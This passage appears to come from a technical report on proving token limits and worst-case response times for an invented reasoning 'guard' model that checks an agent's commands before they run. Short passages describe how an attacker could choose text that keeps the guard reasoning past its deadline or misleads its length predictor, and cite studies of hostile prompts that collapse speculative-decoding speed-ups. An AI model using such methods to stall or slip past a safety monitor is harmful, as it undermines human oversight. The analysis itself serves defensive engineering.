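They also found many unfinished runs in trained models. With greedy decoding, a small recurrent network (an older type of language model) had not finished after 1,500 tokens on about 12% of prompts, but it always finished when sampling from the full vocabulary. For GPT-2, a small transformer by today's standards, 37.91% of greedy runs had not ended after 500 tokens. These runs might have ended later, and the models were not reasoning models. But the same weights gave very different lengths under different decoding rules, so a proof about the weights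 alone would not bound the length of the guard's output.

Truncation can also shorten runs. If the end token has probability 0.97 and the top-*p* threshold is 0.95, the end token is the only candidate and the run has to stop. A guard with top-*p* sampling might therefore have a true maximum below its token limit, whereas one that samples from the full vocabulary can't. To prove a lower maximum, an analyst would have to show that every possible run reaches such a point before the limit, which again means reasoning about all inputs.

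Rounding can remove the floor even without truncation, because computers store values too close to zero as zero (underflow). In float16, exp(−18) rounds to zero, so a token whose logit is 18 below the highest can lose all its probability at temperature 1. Formats with a wider range avoid this in the worked example, but the random draw has limits too. A random number generator with 64-bit seeds has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible seeds, and an event with a probability of 3 × 10⁻²³ may not happen for any of them. The proof of the floor assumes exact arithmetic, so an analyst would have to prove it again for the software that draws the tokens.

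One remedy that Welleck and colleagues propose is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step, however unlikely it is. This restores the floor, but the floor was useless to begin with. Their other remedy is much stronger. They change the model's output layer so that the probability of the end token rises at every step, whatever the text. If ε now stands for a small number that the designer chooses, the end token's probability at step *t* is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Sampling directly from these probabilities then gives

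P(*L* > *n* | *x*) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᐟ²

for every input. With ε at about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, the chance of exceeding 6,000 tokens is at most 0.001. That is the claim set out earlier for the invented guard, proved for all inputs at once.

The drawback is that the end token becomes more likely whether or not the model has finished. With this ε, a run that needs 2,000 tokens to reach its verdict has at least a 54% chance of stopping before it gets there. In the GPT-2 experiment, the modified model ended every run within 500 tokens, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. A plain limit of 6,000 tokens gives a stronger guarantee and doesn't interrupt any shorter run, so there is little reason to build the limit into the weights.

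### Static probabilistic timing analysis

Static probabilistic timing analysis uses a program's code and the probabilities of random events in the program or hardware to compute an upper bound on the pWCET without running the program. Engineers use it, for example, for processors whose cache (a small, fast memory) discards a random entry when it is full. Suppose a program reads from memory three times, and each read misses the cache with probability at most 0.1, whatever happened before. Then the probability that all three reads miss and delay the program is at most 0.001.

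One advantage of a guard model here is that anyone with the weights can calculate the exact probability of every next token, whereas a timing analyst often struggles to get reliable information about a processor. But the condition "whatever happened before" is difficult to satisfy, because a model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text. The only lower bound on the end token's probability that is known to hold for every text is the floor, which is too low to be useful.

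An exact calculation would have to treat each possible text as a separate state. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 22.5 billion texts of two tokens and more than 3 × 10¹⁵ of three. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) encounters the same obstacle to calculating how often a model gives harmful answers, because the number of possible outputs is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the output length.

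Timing analysts handle large numbers of states by grouping them and assuming the worst case for each group. If they group all texts of the same length, the worst case is again the floor. A finer grouping might separate texts that already contain a verdict from those in which the guard is still reasoning. The end token could then have a high minimum probability in the first group, but the analyst would also need to prove how soon the guard reaches a verdict. That depends on what the guard is reasoning about, which an attacker may have chosen. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* avoids this problem by assuming that each run has a single, fixed chance of stopping at each step. This gives a convenient formula for the distribution of lengths, but it describes typical runs, and the paper notes that the actual rate can be calculated only after a run ends.

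Two recent methods compute sound bounds for short outputs from next-token probabilities. Spieker and colleagues build a tree of possible outputs for each prompt. Their program follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, abandons paths whose overall probability falls below 0.01%, and cuts off the rest at 20 tokens. A standard tool for checking probabilistic systems calculates the total probability of finished outputs, abandoned paths and cut-off paths. The result is an interval because the outcomes of the abandoned paths are unknown.

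The method was built to check what a model writes, but its tree also bounds the chance that an output exceeds 20 tokens. That chance is at least the total probability of the cut-off paths and at most the total probability of everything that did not finish. On a model that writes chemical formulas from a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, the cut-off paths had an average probability of 0.018 per prompt. The upper bound is much less informative. On the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, finished outputs made up only 0.248 of the probability on average, so the average upper bound would be about 0.75. Building the tree took 485 seconds per prompt on a laptop, and the paper does not test the method on much longer outputs.

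In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) worked with much larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. At each step, their program extends the most probable unfinished text, and it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a response has some property. The bounds are valid whenever the program stops. The property can be anything a deterministic check of the finished response can establish, which would include ending before a given number of tokens. On two of their three tasks, the program took about two minutes per prompt.

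However, they limited the responses to between 16 and 32 tokens, and they acknowledge that the search grows explosively with length. On those two tasks, they allowed up to 2,500 passes through the model per prompt and ignored texts with a probability below 0.001. A single full-length run of the invented guard takes 8,192 passes. Even if its text were quite predictable, with a probability of 0.9 for each token, the program would abandon every text after 66 tokens. Searching in a different order wouldn't help, because Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text at a time can reach the same tolerance in fewer passes. Their bounds also cover only sampling at temperature 1, and each applies to a single prompt, so the per-input claim would need a separate bound for every input.

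No published method appears to prove a useful limit on a reasoning model's output length, or a useful lower bound on the probability of its end token, for outputs thousands of tokens long. When Wadhwa and colleagues applied their method to two reasoning models, they sampled the reasoning rather than trying to verify it. They drew 50 samples for each of 10 prompts per task and computed bounds only for the short answer that followed each sample.

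## From a token limit to computation and time for one request

The token limit is the only useful bound on a guard model's output that anyone can currently prove, but the agent waiting for the verdict has a deadline in seconds. Converting the limit into a time bound is simplest for a single request running alone on the hardware, because other requests add delays.

An operator could skip the conversion, time complete runs and keep the longest time. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) set deadlines this way for a driving assistant built on Llama 3 models. It ran each model 300 times on prompts written for the driving scenarios and used the longest time as the deadline, which was 186 milliseconds for the smallest model and 613 for the largest. A later run could still take longer. With the invented guard, testing may also never produce a run that reaches 8,192 tokens, which would leave the most important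 case untimed.

### Timing the pieces and adding them up

Hybrid analysis avoids this problem by timing short pieces of a program and combining the results. *Hybrid measurement-based WCET analysis at the source level using object-level traces* (Betts, Merriam and Bernat, 2010) gives two reasons to prefer it to timing whole runs. Testers don't have to find an input that makes every loop repeat as often as it can, because they can add the loop bounds afterwards. They also don't have to make every piece slow in the same run, because the analysis uses the longest time recorded for each piece in any run.

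*TimeWeaver* (Kästner, Pister and colleagues, 2019) describes a commercial tool that starts with a control flow analysis of the compiled program. Tracing hardware inside the processor then records when the running program passes certain points. The tool keeps the longest time recorded for each stretch between two points, and path analysis combines these times. If four paths lead from the first point to the second and three from the second to the third, testers need to exercise seven short paths instead of 12 long ones.

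For loops, the tool extrapolates beyond the recordings. If they show a loop repeating at most five times but the code allows seven, the tool multiplies the time of the slowest recorded iteration by seven. The decode phase suits this method almost ideally because it repeats nearly the same work for every token, a single request supplies hundreds or thousands of measurements, and the token limit is the loop bound. A tester who has never seen the guard generate more than 3,000 tokens can still estimate how long 8,192 would take.

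The result is an estimate, even though part of the method is a proof. On 12 test programs, the tool's figures were 0 to 18% above the longest complete run, but Kästner and colleagues call them safe only with respect to the recordings supplied. A real run can exceed the total if no test triggered the slowest behaviour of some piece. How to test the pieces thoroughly enough is an open research question, according to Betts and colleagues. In *TimeWeaver for ARM combines static analysis with non-intrusive measurements*, the toolmaker AbsInt presents the time bounds as valuable for soft real-time systems, which can tolerate an occasional late result.

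Measurement can also slow down the program being measured. For a 226-line program, Betts and colleagues estimated 20.3 microseconds with inserted timing code and 11.9 with tracing hardware. With a language model, an operator can mostly avoid this slowdown by timing the whole decode phase at several lengths and calculating the time per step from the differences.

### What prefill and decode cost

Decode steps are similar but not identical. *How to Compute Worst-Case Execution Time by Optimization Modulo Theory* (2014) warns that adding up the worst time for each block of code may be too simple, because a block's time can depend on what ran before it. In decoding, a step's time depends on earlier steps mainly through the length of the key-value cache, which is easy to calculate.

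Fan, Zou and Ma (2026), in *TimeBill*, derive the cost of each phase from the arithmetic inside a transformer. During prefill, attention compares the input tokens with one another, so its work grows with the square of their number. The feed-forward layers process each token separately, and the final layer does the same work whatever the length of the input. For *N* input tokens, the time is therefore

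prefill time = *aN*² + *bN* + *c*.

In a decode step, only one new token passes through the model, and attention compares it with the *K* tokens in the cache:

step time = *pK* + *q*.

The letters *a*, *b*, *c*, *p* and *q* stand for constants that an engineer fits to measurements of one model on one machine. The cache holds *N* tokens at the first step and grows by one each time. Adding up *n* steps gives the total time for a request:

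*T* = *aN*² + *bN* + *c* + *qn* + *p*[*Nn* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2].

Prefill already yields the first output token, so this formula counts one step too many, which for a long run makes no practical difference.

The constants *p* and *q* have a physical meaning. Patwari, Sirasao and Das (2025), in *Forecasting LLM Inference Performance via Hardware-Agnostic Analytical Modeling*, found that in the decode phases they studied, moving data from memory took far longer than the arithmetic. Each decode step reads the model's weights, which takes the same time whatever the text, and the cache, which takes longer as it grows.

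The hypothetical guard takes 0.4 seconds for prefill, and each decode step takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.0002 milliseconds per cached token. These figures would fit a model with 10 billion weights of two bytes each, running on a processor that reads two terabytes per second. Reading the 20 gigabytes of weights takes 10 milliseconds, and reading 0.4 megabytes of cached data per token adds 0.0002 milliseconds for each one. If each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, decoding 8,192 tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, excluding attention. Prefill of 4,000 tokens takes about half as many operations, but it finishes in 0.4 seconds because the processor handles the tokens together and doesn't have to reread all the weights for each one.

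| Tokens generated | Prefill (s) | Fixed part of the steps (s) | Reading the cache (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 22.4 |
| 5,200 | 0.4 | 52.0 | 6.9 | 59.3 |
| 8,192 | 0.4 | 81.9 | 13.3 | 95.6 |

At its token limit, the guard takes about 96 seconds to return a verdict, so it misses its 60-second deadline even when the software enforces that limit.

Because steps slow down as the cache grows, multiplying the slowest step seen in testing by the token limit can underestimate the worst-case time. Suppose the longest test run stopped after 1,000 tokens. Its slowest step would take 11.0 milliseconds, and 8,192 such steps plus prefill would take 90.5 seconds. That is about five seconds too low, because the later steps are slower than any in the test. Using the time of the last possible step, 12.4 milliseconds, for every step gives about 102 seconds. This overestimates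 the total, which is safe for an upper bound.

Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*, tested the same formula on reasoning models. They ran three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. They fitted the decode constants to 100 exam questions and checked the predictions on 50 others. The average error in total time was about 0.5%. Prefill was harder to predict, with average errors between 8 and 13%, partly because the hardware pads the input to a multiple of 128 tokens, which makes prefill time rise in steps. These errors hardly affected the total because decoding took more than 99.5% of the time.

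### From the deadline back to a token limit

An operator can also run the calculation in reverse. For the invented guard, prefill leaves 59.6 seconds for decoding, and with times in seconds the largest possible *n* satisfies

0.01*n* + 0.0000002 × [4,000*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2] ≤ 59.6.

Solving the quadratic gives 5,262 tokens. A run of 5,200 tokens would finish in 59.3 seconds, so the guard can write at most about 5,200 tokens and still meet its deadline. An operator who forgot the cache and divided 59.6 seconds by 10 milliseconds would set the limit at 5,960 tokens, and a full-length run would take 68 seconds.

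The same deadline allows far fewer tokens on slower hardware. The largest model in Kubwimana and Huang's tests took about 0.187 seconds per token, so 60 seconds would allow roughly 320 tokens even if prefill took no time.

A limit of 5,200 leaves the invented guard only 0.7 seconds to spare. When Fan and colleagues fitted the two formulas to a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A40 processor, the average error was 1.22% for prefill and 1.69% for a decode step. Errors in both directions would largely cancel over thousands of steps. But if every step of the guard took 1.69% longer than the formula predicts, for example because the processor had heated up and slowed down, a run of 5,200 tokens would take 60.3 seconds and miss the deadline. Lowering the limit to 5,000 would leave enough time even if every step took 5% longer than predicted.

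The size of the margin is harder to choose. An average error does not show how slow a step can get, and a strict hybrid analysis would use the slowest step on record. If one step in testing took 15 milliseconds, assuming that time for every step would reduce the limit to about 3,970 tokens. That is probably far too cautious, since a brief interruption rarely affects thousands of steps in a row. For this reason, TimeWeaver lets users discard a chosen percentage of the slowest times, but users who do this can no longer claim that the total covers everything in the recordings.

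### A bound on work and evidence about time

Provided the software works, the guard can't generate more than 5,200 tokens on any machine, but the 59.3-second figure comes from measurements on one machine.

Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, shows how to treat computation and time separately. A scan matcher helps a self-driving car find its position by fitting each laser scan to a map. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, it has 100 milliseconds to do so. Takano's version, written in Rust, makes at most 31 passes over at most 2,000 points and compares each point with at most 64 nearby pieces of the map. It therefore makes at most 31 × 2,000 × 64 = 3,968,000 comparisons, and Takano constructed an input that requires exactly that many.

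The timing tests ran ten difficult inputs 3,000 times each on both the Rust version and the original C++ version. The longest run took 610.5 milliseconds in Rust and 988.2 in C++. The input with the slowest Rust run needed 3,625,153 comparisons, which was not the highest count, because the program also spends time searching the map and moving data. When Takano ran eight of the inputs on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, the Rust program's work counts were the same as on the desktop processor, but the heaviest input took 9.9 seconds, about 17 times as long as on the desktop.

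Takano also estimates how many points can be processed before the 100-millisecond deadline. The longest measured times rose almost linearly with the number of points, and the line reaches 100 milliseconds at about 313 points in Rust and 197 in C++. Takano states that these figures are not WCET bounds or hard limits on what to admit. Takano also declines to extrapolate to rarer, longer times, because successive timings were too strongly correlated for the usual statistics.

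The operator of the invented guard can follow the same practice and state the token limit and the measured time separately. The first statement is that no call generates more than 5,200 tokens. The second is that full-length runs on a named processor and software version took at most a stated number of seconds in a stated number of tests. If the hardware changes, the token limit still holds, but the operator has to measure the time again.

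### TimeBill and the predicted worst case

Fan and colleagues go further by trying to predict a separate "WCET" for each request before decoding begins. Their system, TimeBill, is meant for robots, vehicles and factories, where a language model has to respond in time but a rushed answer may be poor.

A small language model with half a billion parameters first predicts the length of the main model's response. It chooses among 512 ranges of 16 tokens each, up to 8,192 tokens, and the system uses the top of the chosen range. Fan and colleagues trained it on the lengths of the main model's responses to prompts from a public chatbot collection. Its predictions were off by 42.7 tokens on average, compared with 105.7 and 109.0 for two earlier predictors that sort responses into five or ten classes. A version that predicted the exact number of tokens instead of a range was off by 64.2.

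TimeBill then multiplies the predicted length by a pessimistic factor, *k*, and cuts the result off at the token limit:

assumed length = min(*k* × predicted length, token limit).

The cost formulas convert this length into seconds. If the total exceeds the deadline, TimeBill deletes part of the prompt's key-value cache after prefill so that each later step reads less. It deletes only as much as the calculation requires, up to 95%.

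The tests used a set of tasks with long inputs and deadlines from 5 to 10 seconds. TimeBill had the highest average answer quality of the methods compared, and it completed about as many responses in time as a system that always deleted 95% of the cache. Fan and colleagues then varied *k* from 1 to 8 with a 5-second deadline, counting any late response as empty. Raising *k* from 1 to 5 improved both the share of responses that finished in time and the average quality, so some responses were late at the lower settings. From 6 to 8, average quality fell because TimeBill was deleting too much of the cache. Fan and colleagues use 5 by default and note that this value is common in hard real-time systems, where a missed deadline counts as a failure.

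This is good evidence that TimeBill makes sensible trade-offs on ordinary requests, but its "WCET" is an estimate. If *k* times the predicted length is below the token limit, the model can generate more tokens than the estimate assumes. Suppose the predictor expects 400 tokens from the invented guard. With *k* at 5, the assumed length is 2,000 tokens and the calculated worst case is 22.4 seconds. If the command under review contains a puzzle that keeps the guard reasoning for 6,000 tokens, the run takes 68.8 seconds. An attacker can look for text that leads the predictor to expect a short response but makes the guard generate a long one, and the predictor was trained only on ordinary prompts.

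The estimate can also fail by chance. A prompt's longest outputs can be more than ten times its median length, as in the chatbot experiment described earlier, so even a predictor that always gave the correct median would sometimes need a factor well above 5.

In one of the paper's tests, the calculated WCET appears to work as an upper bound. The test confirms that the WCET formulas work when the length has a hard limit, but it doesn't show whether *k* times a prediction is a safe length. The token limit was 64, and the predictor's shortest possible prediction is 16 tokens. Multiplying 16 by the default *k* of 5 gives 80, which is already over the limit, so the assumed length was 64 for every request.

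Removing most of the cache wouldn't make the hypothetical guard fast enough either. Dropping 95% of its 4,000 input tokens would save 0.76 milliseconds per step, and a run of 8,192 tokens would still take about 89 seconds. It would also discard most of the stored data about the policy and the command that the guard is supposed to check.

### When steps take different amounts of time

The conversion works because each decode step yields one token and takes a predictable time. Several common ways of running models upset this.

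A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends every token through only a few of them. *The qs Inequality* (2026) notes that the attention part of a step is largely the same as in an ordinary model, so the cache term in the formula still applies. The fixed term depends on how many experts' weights the processor has to read. When one request decodes one token at a time, every token uses the same number of experts, so each step should take about the same time if all the weights are in fast memory. The choice of experts matters more on small devices. *ProfInfer* (2026) explains that how often the same experts are reused affects traffic to memory and disk, and therefore speed.

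The variation grows when the model processes several tokens together, because different tokens may need different experts. If each token uses 8 of 128 experts, five tokens together may need 8 to 40 distinct experts in each layer. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) describes decode time as effectively linear in the number of distinct experts in use, and *BASE* (2026) found a nearly linear relationship between decode time and the number of experts allowed per layer on three model designs.

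Even when a request runs alone, one step can process several tokens if the software uses speculative decoding. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model accepts them up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. One round takes the time of the main model's pass plus the time to draft each token (*An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, 2026). Every round produces at least one token, so the token limit also caps the number of rounds.

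Speculative decoding makes typical runs faster but can make the worst case slower. Suppose the invented guard drafts four tokens per round at 1 millisecond each, and the main model's check takes 11 milliseconds plus the usual time for the cache. If the main model accepts every draft, 8,192 tokens take about 28 seconds. If it rejects every draft, they take about 137 seconds, compared with 96 without speculative decoding. To guarantee meeting the 60-second deadline under these assumptions, the operator would have to lower the limit to about 3,680 tokens.

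Rejecting every draft is an extreme case, but an operator can't rely on the average acceptance rate. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that acceptance varied strongly between requests, datasets and positions in the text. Attackers can also target it. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) and *Speedbumps* (2026) both study hostile inputs that remove the speed-up. Such an attack needs no extra tokens, so a token limit won't stop it.

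An engineer with enough measurements can still model how long a round of speculative decoding takes. In *The Limits of Speculation*, Amankulov and Mamatin (2026) recorded 925,752 rounds on a mixture-of-experts model that handled one request at a time. A formula using the number of drafted tokens, the length of the text and the number of distinct experts predicted the main model's checking time with an average error below 0.6%. But the number of experts isn't known until the model has processed the text, so a cautious conversion from tokens to time must assume the maximum. The formula's constants also apply only to that model, processor and software, and Amankulov and Mamatin did not separately measure how much recording slowed the system.

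Some systems run several lines of reasoning in parallel and choose an answer by vote. On the Jetson computer, Kubwimana and Huang found that increasing the number of branches from one to 64 roughly doubled the decode time. That is a small increase for 64 times as many tokens, but a token limit calculated from the step time for one branch would be about twice as high as the deadline allows. To bound computation as well as time, the token limit also has to cover all the branches. *BOSS* (2026) shows how to do this for a system that makes several calls on one problem. It gives each call its own limit and, before starting the call, checks that the prompt plus the longest possible output fits within the remaining shared budget. The total can therefore never exceed the budget.

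Tool calls add time that the cost formulas don't cover. In tests for *JS²* (2026), running the model took 99.87% of an agent's total time on a set of coding tasks but only 60.46% on one set of web searches, where the agent had to wait for pages to load. The guard can't control how fast a website responds, so each tool needs a time limit. It also needs a limit on the length of its result, which the model has to process and keep in its cache. If the hypothetical guard could make one tool call that took up to 5 seconds and returned up to 2,000 tokens, and processing those tokens took another 0.2 seconds, its token limit would have to fall from about 5,200 to about 4,600.

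## What ordinary test runs can show

A limit of 5,200 tokens lets the hypothetical guard meet its 60-second deadline, but it also cuts off any check that needs more tokens. Before setting that limit, the operator should measure how often it would cut off checks of ordinary requests. That rate depends on what people send and what the model tends to write, so the operator has to run the guard many times and count the checks that need more than 5,200 tokens.

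### The recorded maximum and the safety margin

Measurement-based timing analysis takes the longest time observed across many test runs. It starts with a measurement protocol, which is a plan of which inputs to try and which state to put the hardware in before each run. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean explain that testers usually don't know which inputs or hardware states produce the worst case, and may be unable to put the hardware in a particular state.

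The longest recorded run is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and it depends on how many runs the tester made. If *N* + 1 runs are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the longest, so the probability that the last one is longer than all the others is at most 1/(*N* + 1). In the earlier example, the longest of 10,000 test runs was 3,000 tokens. The chance that the next run is longer is at most about 1 in 10,000. But if the tester makes another 10,000 runs, there is a roughly even chance that at least one of them will be longer.

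The customary 20% margin would raise the figure from 3,000 to 3,600 tokens, but it guarantees nothing. How much it helps depends on how quickly long runs become rare. If the chance of exceeding *n* tokens falls exponentially, with a mean length of 500, the margin eliminates 70% of the exceedances. If that chance is proportional to 1/*n*, it eliminates only 17%. If the guard sometimes gets stuck repeating itself until the software stops it, those runs will still exceed the higher figure.

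### Designing a test for a guard model

Someone testing the invented guard could draw requests at random from the operator's logs, keeping duplicates so that common commands appear in proportion to their use. The model, serving software, temperature and reasoning effort should match those used in operation, and each run needs a new random seed.

Changing the temperature for convenience can badly distort the results. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open reasoning models on competition mathematics at six temperatures, with 20 runs per problem at each. With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B fell into repetitive loops in 30% of its outputs, but the loops largely disappeared at high temperatures. A tester who chose greedy decoding to make runs repeatable would therefore measure a different distribution of lengths from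 the one at higher temperatures.

The token limit has to be higher than the length of interest. A limit of 8,192 is enough to count runs that exceed 5,200 tokens, but a run cut off at 8,192 might have finished at 8,200 or never. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Raising the limit to, say, 32,768 would help separate slow runs from stuck ones, though even a much higher limit can be too low. *The Price of Thinking* used a limit of 64,000 tokens for tests on competition problems, and in a preliminary round some calls to Claude Sonnet 5 on one problem reached that limit without giving an answer. None of the 360 calls in the main test reached it.

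The tester should also record how each run ended. *The Price of Thinking* sorted every call into one of five categories, including calls that ran out of tokens and calls that failed at the provider, and kept them all in the results. A test program that discards timed-out calls would delete the long runs the operator is looking for.

A few runs per prompt may be enough to estimate average output length. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), 5 to 18 runs per question gave a stable average for models at lower temperatures, but two models at temperature 2.0 needed far more runs than the experiment had. Finding rare long outputs also takes more runs. If a prompt produces a very long output once in 100 runs, 20 runs have only an 18% chance of including one.

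### Variation between prompts and between runs

Output lengths vary because prompts differ and because the same prompt gives different outputs. The law of total variance separates the two:

Var(*L*) = Var(E[*L* | *x*]) + E[Var(*L* | *x*)].

The first term measures how much the average length differs from prompt to prompt. The second is the variance between runs of the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

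Suppose half of the invented guard's requests take 200 tokens on average and the other half take 1,000, and the standard deviation between runs of any one request is 100. The variance between prompts is 400² = 160,000, and the variance between runs is 100² = 10,000. With *m* prompts and *k* runs of each, the variance of the estimated overall average is

160,000/*m* + 10,000/(*mk*).

A tester who runs 30 prompts 100 times each gets a standard error of about 73 tokens. Running 3,000 prompts once each takes the same number of runs and reduces the error to about 7.5 tokens. Repeating the same 30 prompts more times would hardly help, because it doesn't reduce the error that comes from sampling only 30 prompts.

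The traffic claim is therefore best tested with as many different requests as possible. The per-input claim requires repeated runs of each request, so an operator interested in both claims needs two sets of tests.

A reasoning model's reasoning length varies when it repeats the same problem, and some models vary more than others. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 competition problems. For a single problem, the standard deviation of the reasoning length averaged 38% of the mean for GPT-5 Mini, 24% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Gemini 3 Flash. Even Gemini 3 Flash sometimes used twice as many reasoning tokens in one run as in another. The length of a question barely predicted how much compute the answer would take, so a tester can't find the requests that need the most compute by picking the longest ones.

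A handful of repeated calls can miss the variation in cost. *The Price of Thinking* reports five identical calls on one problem, with high effort requested explicitly, that cost between $0.000648 and $0.391888, a factor of about 600. Only the most expensive call gave the correct answer. Another five calls on the same problem left the effort unspecified, which defaults to high. All five gave a wrong answer at the lowest price, so a tester with only those results would have concluded that the cost doesn't vary.

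Whole agent tasks can vary less than that. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cost differed between runs of the same coding task by a median factor of 1.34, though the absolute spread grew almost in proportion to the average cost.

### How long outputs are distributed

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* reports the largest of these repeated-run experiments, a chatbot study with 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. On average, the 99th percentile of a prompt's output lengths was 10.77 times the median. The ratio was about 7 for prompts that asked for code or structured output and 16.5 for conversation and role-play. The longest 10% of outputs contained 35.7% of all tokens.

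The experiment also tested whether standard probability distributions fit each prompt's 100 lengths. A fit passed if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, did not reject it at the 5% level.

| Distribution | Prompts where the fit passed |
|---|---|
| Log-t | 93.1% |
| Log-normal | 60.3% |
| Gamma | 32.0% |
| Weibull | 19.0% |
| Exponential | 10.7% |

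A constant chance of stopping at each step would produce an exponential distribution of lengths, which fits badly. In a log-t distribution, the logarithm of the length follows Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

The 93.1% figure is good evidence about typical lengths but weak evidence about extreme ones. The test is least sensitive at the ends of a distribution, and in 100 runs only about one observation falls beyond the 99th percentile. A curve also passes more easily when it has been fitted to the same data, which makes the exponential's failure more convincing and the log-t's success less so.

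Wang and colleagues found milder variation with two small models on mathematics, coding, long-text and chat prompts. A run's length typically differed from the median for its prompt by 11 to 18%. A guard's run lengths might follow either pattern, and the operator can only find out by testing that guard on its own traffic.

### Where a power law could come from

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* also offers a mathematical explanation for the long tails. It assumes that each run has its own fixed probability *p* of stopping at each step, and that *p* varies from run to run. A run with rate *p* gets past *n* tokens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *f*(*p*) is the density of the rates, averaging over all runs gives

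P(*L* > *n*) = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ *f*(*p*) d*p*.

When *n* is large, runs with high rates have almost all ended, so only the behaviour of *f* near zero matters. The theorem assumes that *f*(*p*) is close to *c* · *p*ᵅ⁻¹ there, for some positive constants *c* and α. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Substituting *u* = *np* then gives

P(*L* > *n*) ≈ (*c*/*n*ᵅ) ∫₀^∞ *u*ᵅ⁻¹ e⁻ᵘ d*u* = *c* · Γ(α)/*n*ᵅ,

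where Γ, the gamma function, is the name for that integral. The chance of a long run therefore falls as a power of *n*, even though every individual run has an exponential tail.

In the simplest case, the rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so *c* and α are both 1 and the exact chance of a run getting past *n* tokens is 1/(*n* + 1). About one run in 8,193 gets past 8,192 tokens. If every run instead had the average rate of 0.5, the chance would be about 1 in 10²⁴⁶⁶. Nearly all the long runs come from the few with very low rates. The longer a run has lasted, the lower its rate is likely to be, so a run that has reached 2,000 tokens has about an even chance of reaching 4,000, and if it does, about an even chance of reaching 8,000.

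### Whether the assumption holds

A fixed stopping rate describes a guard model poorly, because the end token is very unlikely while the guard is reasoning and very likely once it has written its verdict. If the guard always worked through the same ten-point checklist and then stopped, its output lengths would cluster around one value and the tail could be short. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that early choices largely determine whether a response will be brief or wordy, which is plausible for chat. The theorem also needs stopping rates arbitrarily close to zero, which no experiment with a token limit can check. Runs of at most 8,192 tokens give almost no information about whether some runs have a stopping rate of one in a million.

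The log-t fits don't confirm the theorem either. Far enough out, the tail of a log-t distribution falls as a power of the logarithm of *n*, which is slower than any power of *n*. The fitted curve and the theorem therefore imply different tails for extremely long runs, and 100 outputs per prompt are too few to determine which is right.

The proven floor under the end token's probability seems to contradict the power law, since it rules out rates below some ε. In the example with equally likely rates, restricting them to values between ε and 1 changes the answer to

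P(*L* > *n*) = (1 − ε)ⁿ/(*n* + 1).

The factor (1 − ε)ⁿ eventually makes the tail fall geometrically, but only when *n* is comparable to 1/ε, which is tens of sextillions of tokens for the earlier value of 3 × 10⁻²³. At 8,192 tokens, the factor differs from 1 by less than one part in a quintillion. A power law can therefore describe the tail very well at every length a real system could reach, and the floor doesn't help the operator.

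### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models also produce long runs by getting stuck in loops, which a smooth power law does not describe. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that repeat the same digits or sentences, and found that the model's uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero when a loop starts. Pipis and colleagues likewise found that a model becomes more confident in continuing a repetition as the repetition goes on. The chance of drawing the end token can therefore become very small and remain so.

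If a run enters a permanent loop with probability *q*, and *S*(*n*) is the chance that any other run exceeds *n* tokens, then for large *n*

P(*L* > *n*) ≈ *q* + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*n*).

As *n* grows, the curve levels off at *q* instead of falling towards zero. In a test of the invented guard, runs would cluster at the token limit, perhaps with none ending between 3,000 and 8,192 tokens. Lowering the limit to 5,200 would then lose no verdicts, since the runs it interrupts would never have produced one.

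How often loops occur depends heavily on the task. Duan and colleagues wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes, and called the collection LoopBench. They compared it with AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and a sample of questions from SuperGPQA, a broad test of academic knowledge. Some of the results, for models from 2025, were:

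| Model | Loops on AIME 2025 | Loops on SuperGPQA | Loops on LoopBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.67% | 7.50% | 62.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 1.00% | 30.72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 15.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 0% | 0% | 5.29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 0% | 0% | 4.71% |

A tester who used only AIME and SuperGPQA would have recorded no loops for three of these models. Looping also varies with problem difficulty. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of greedy runs on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

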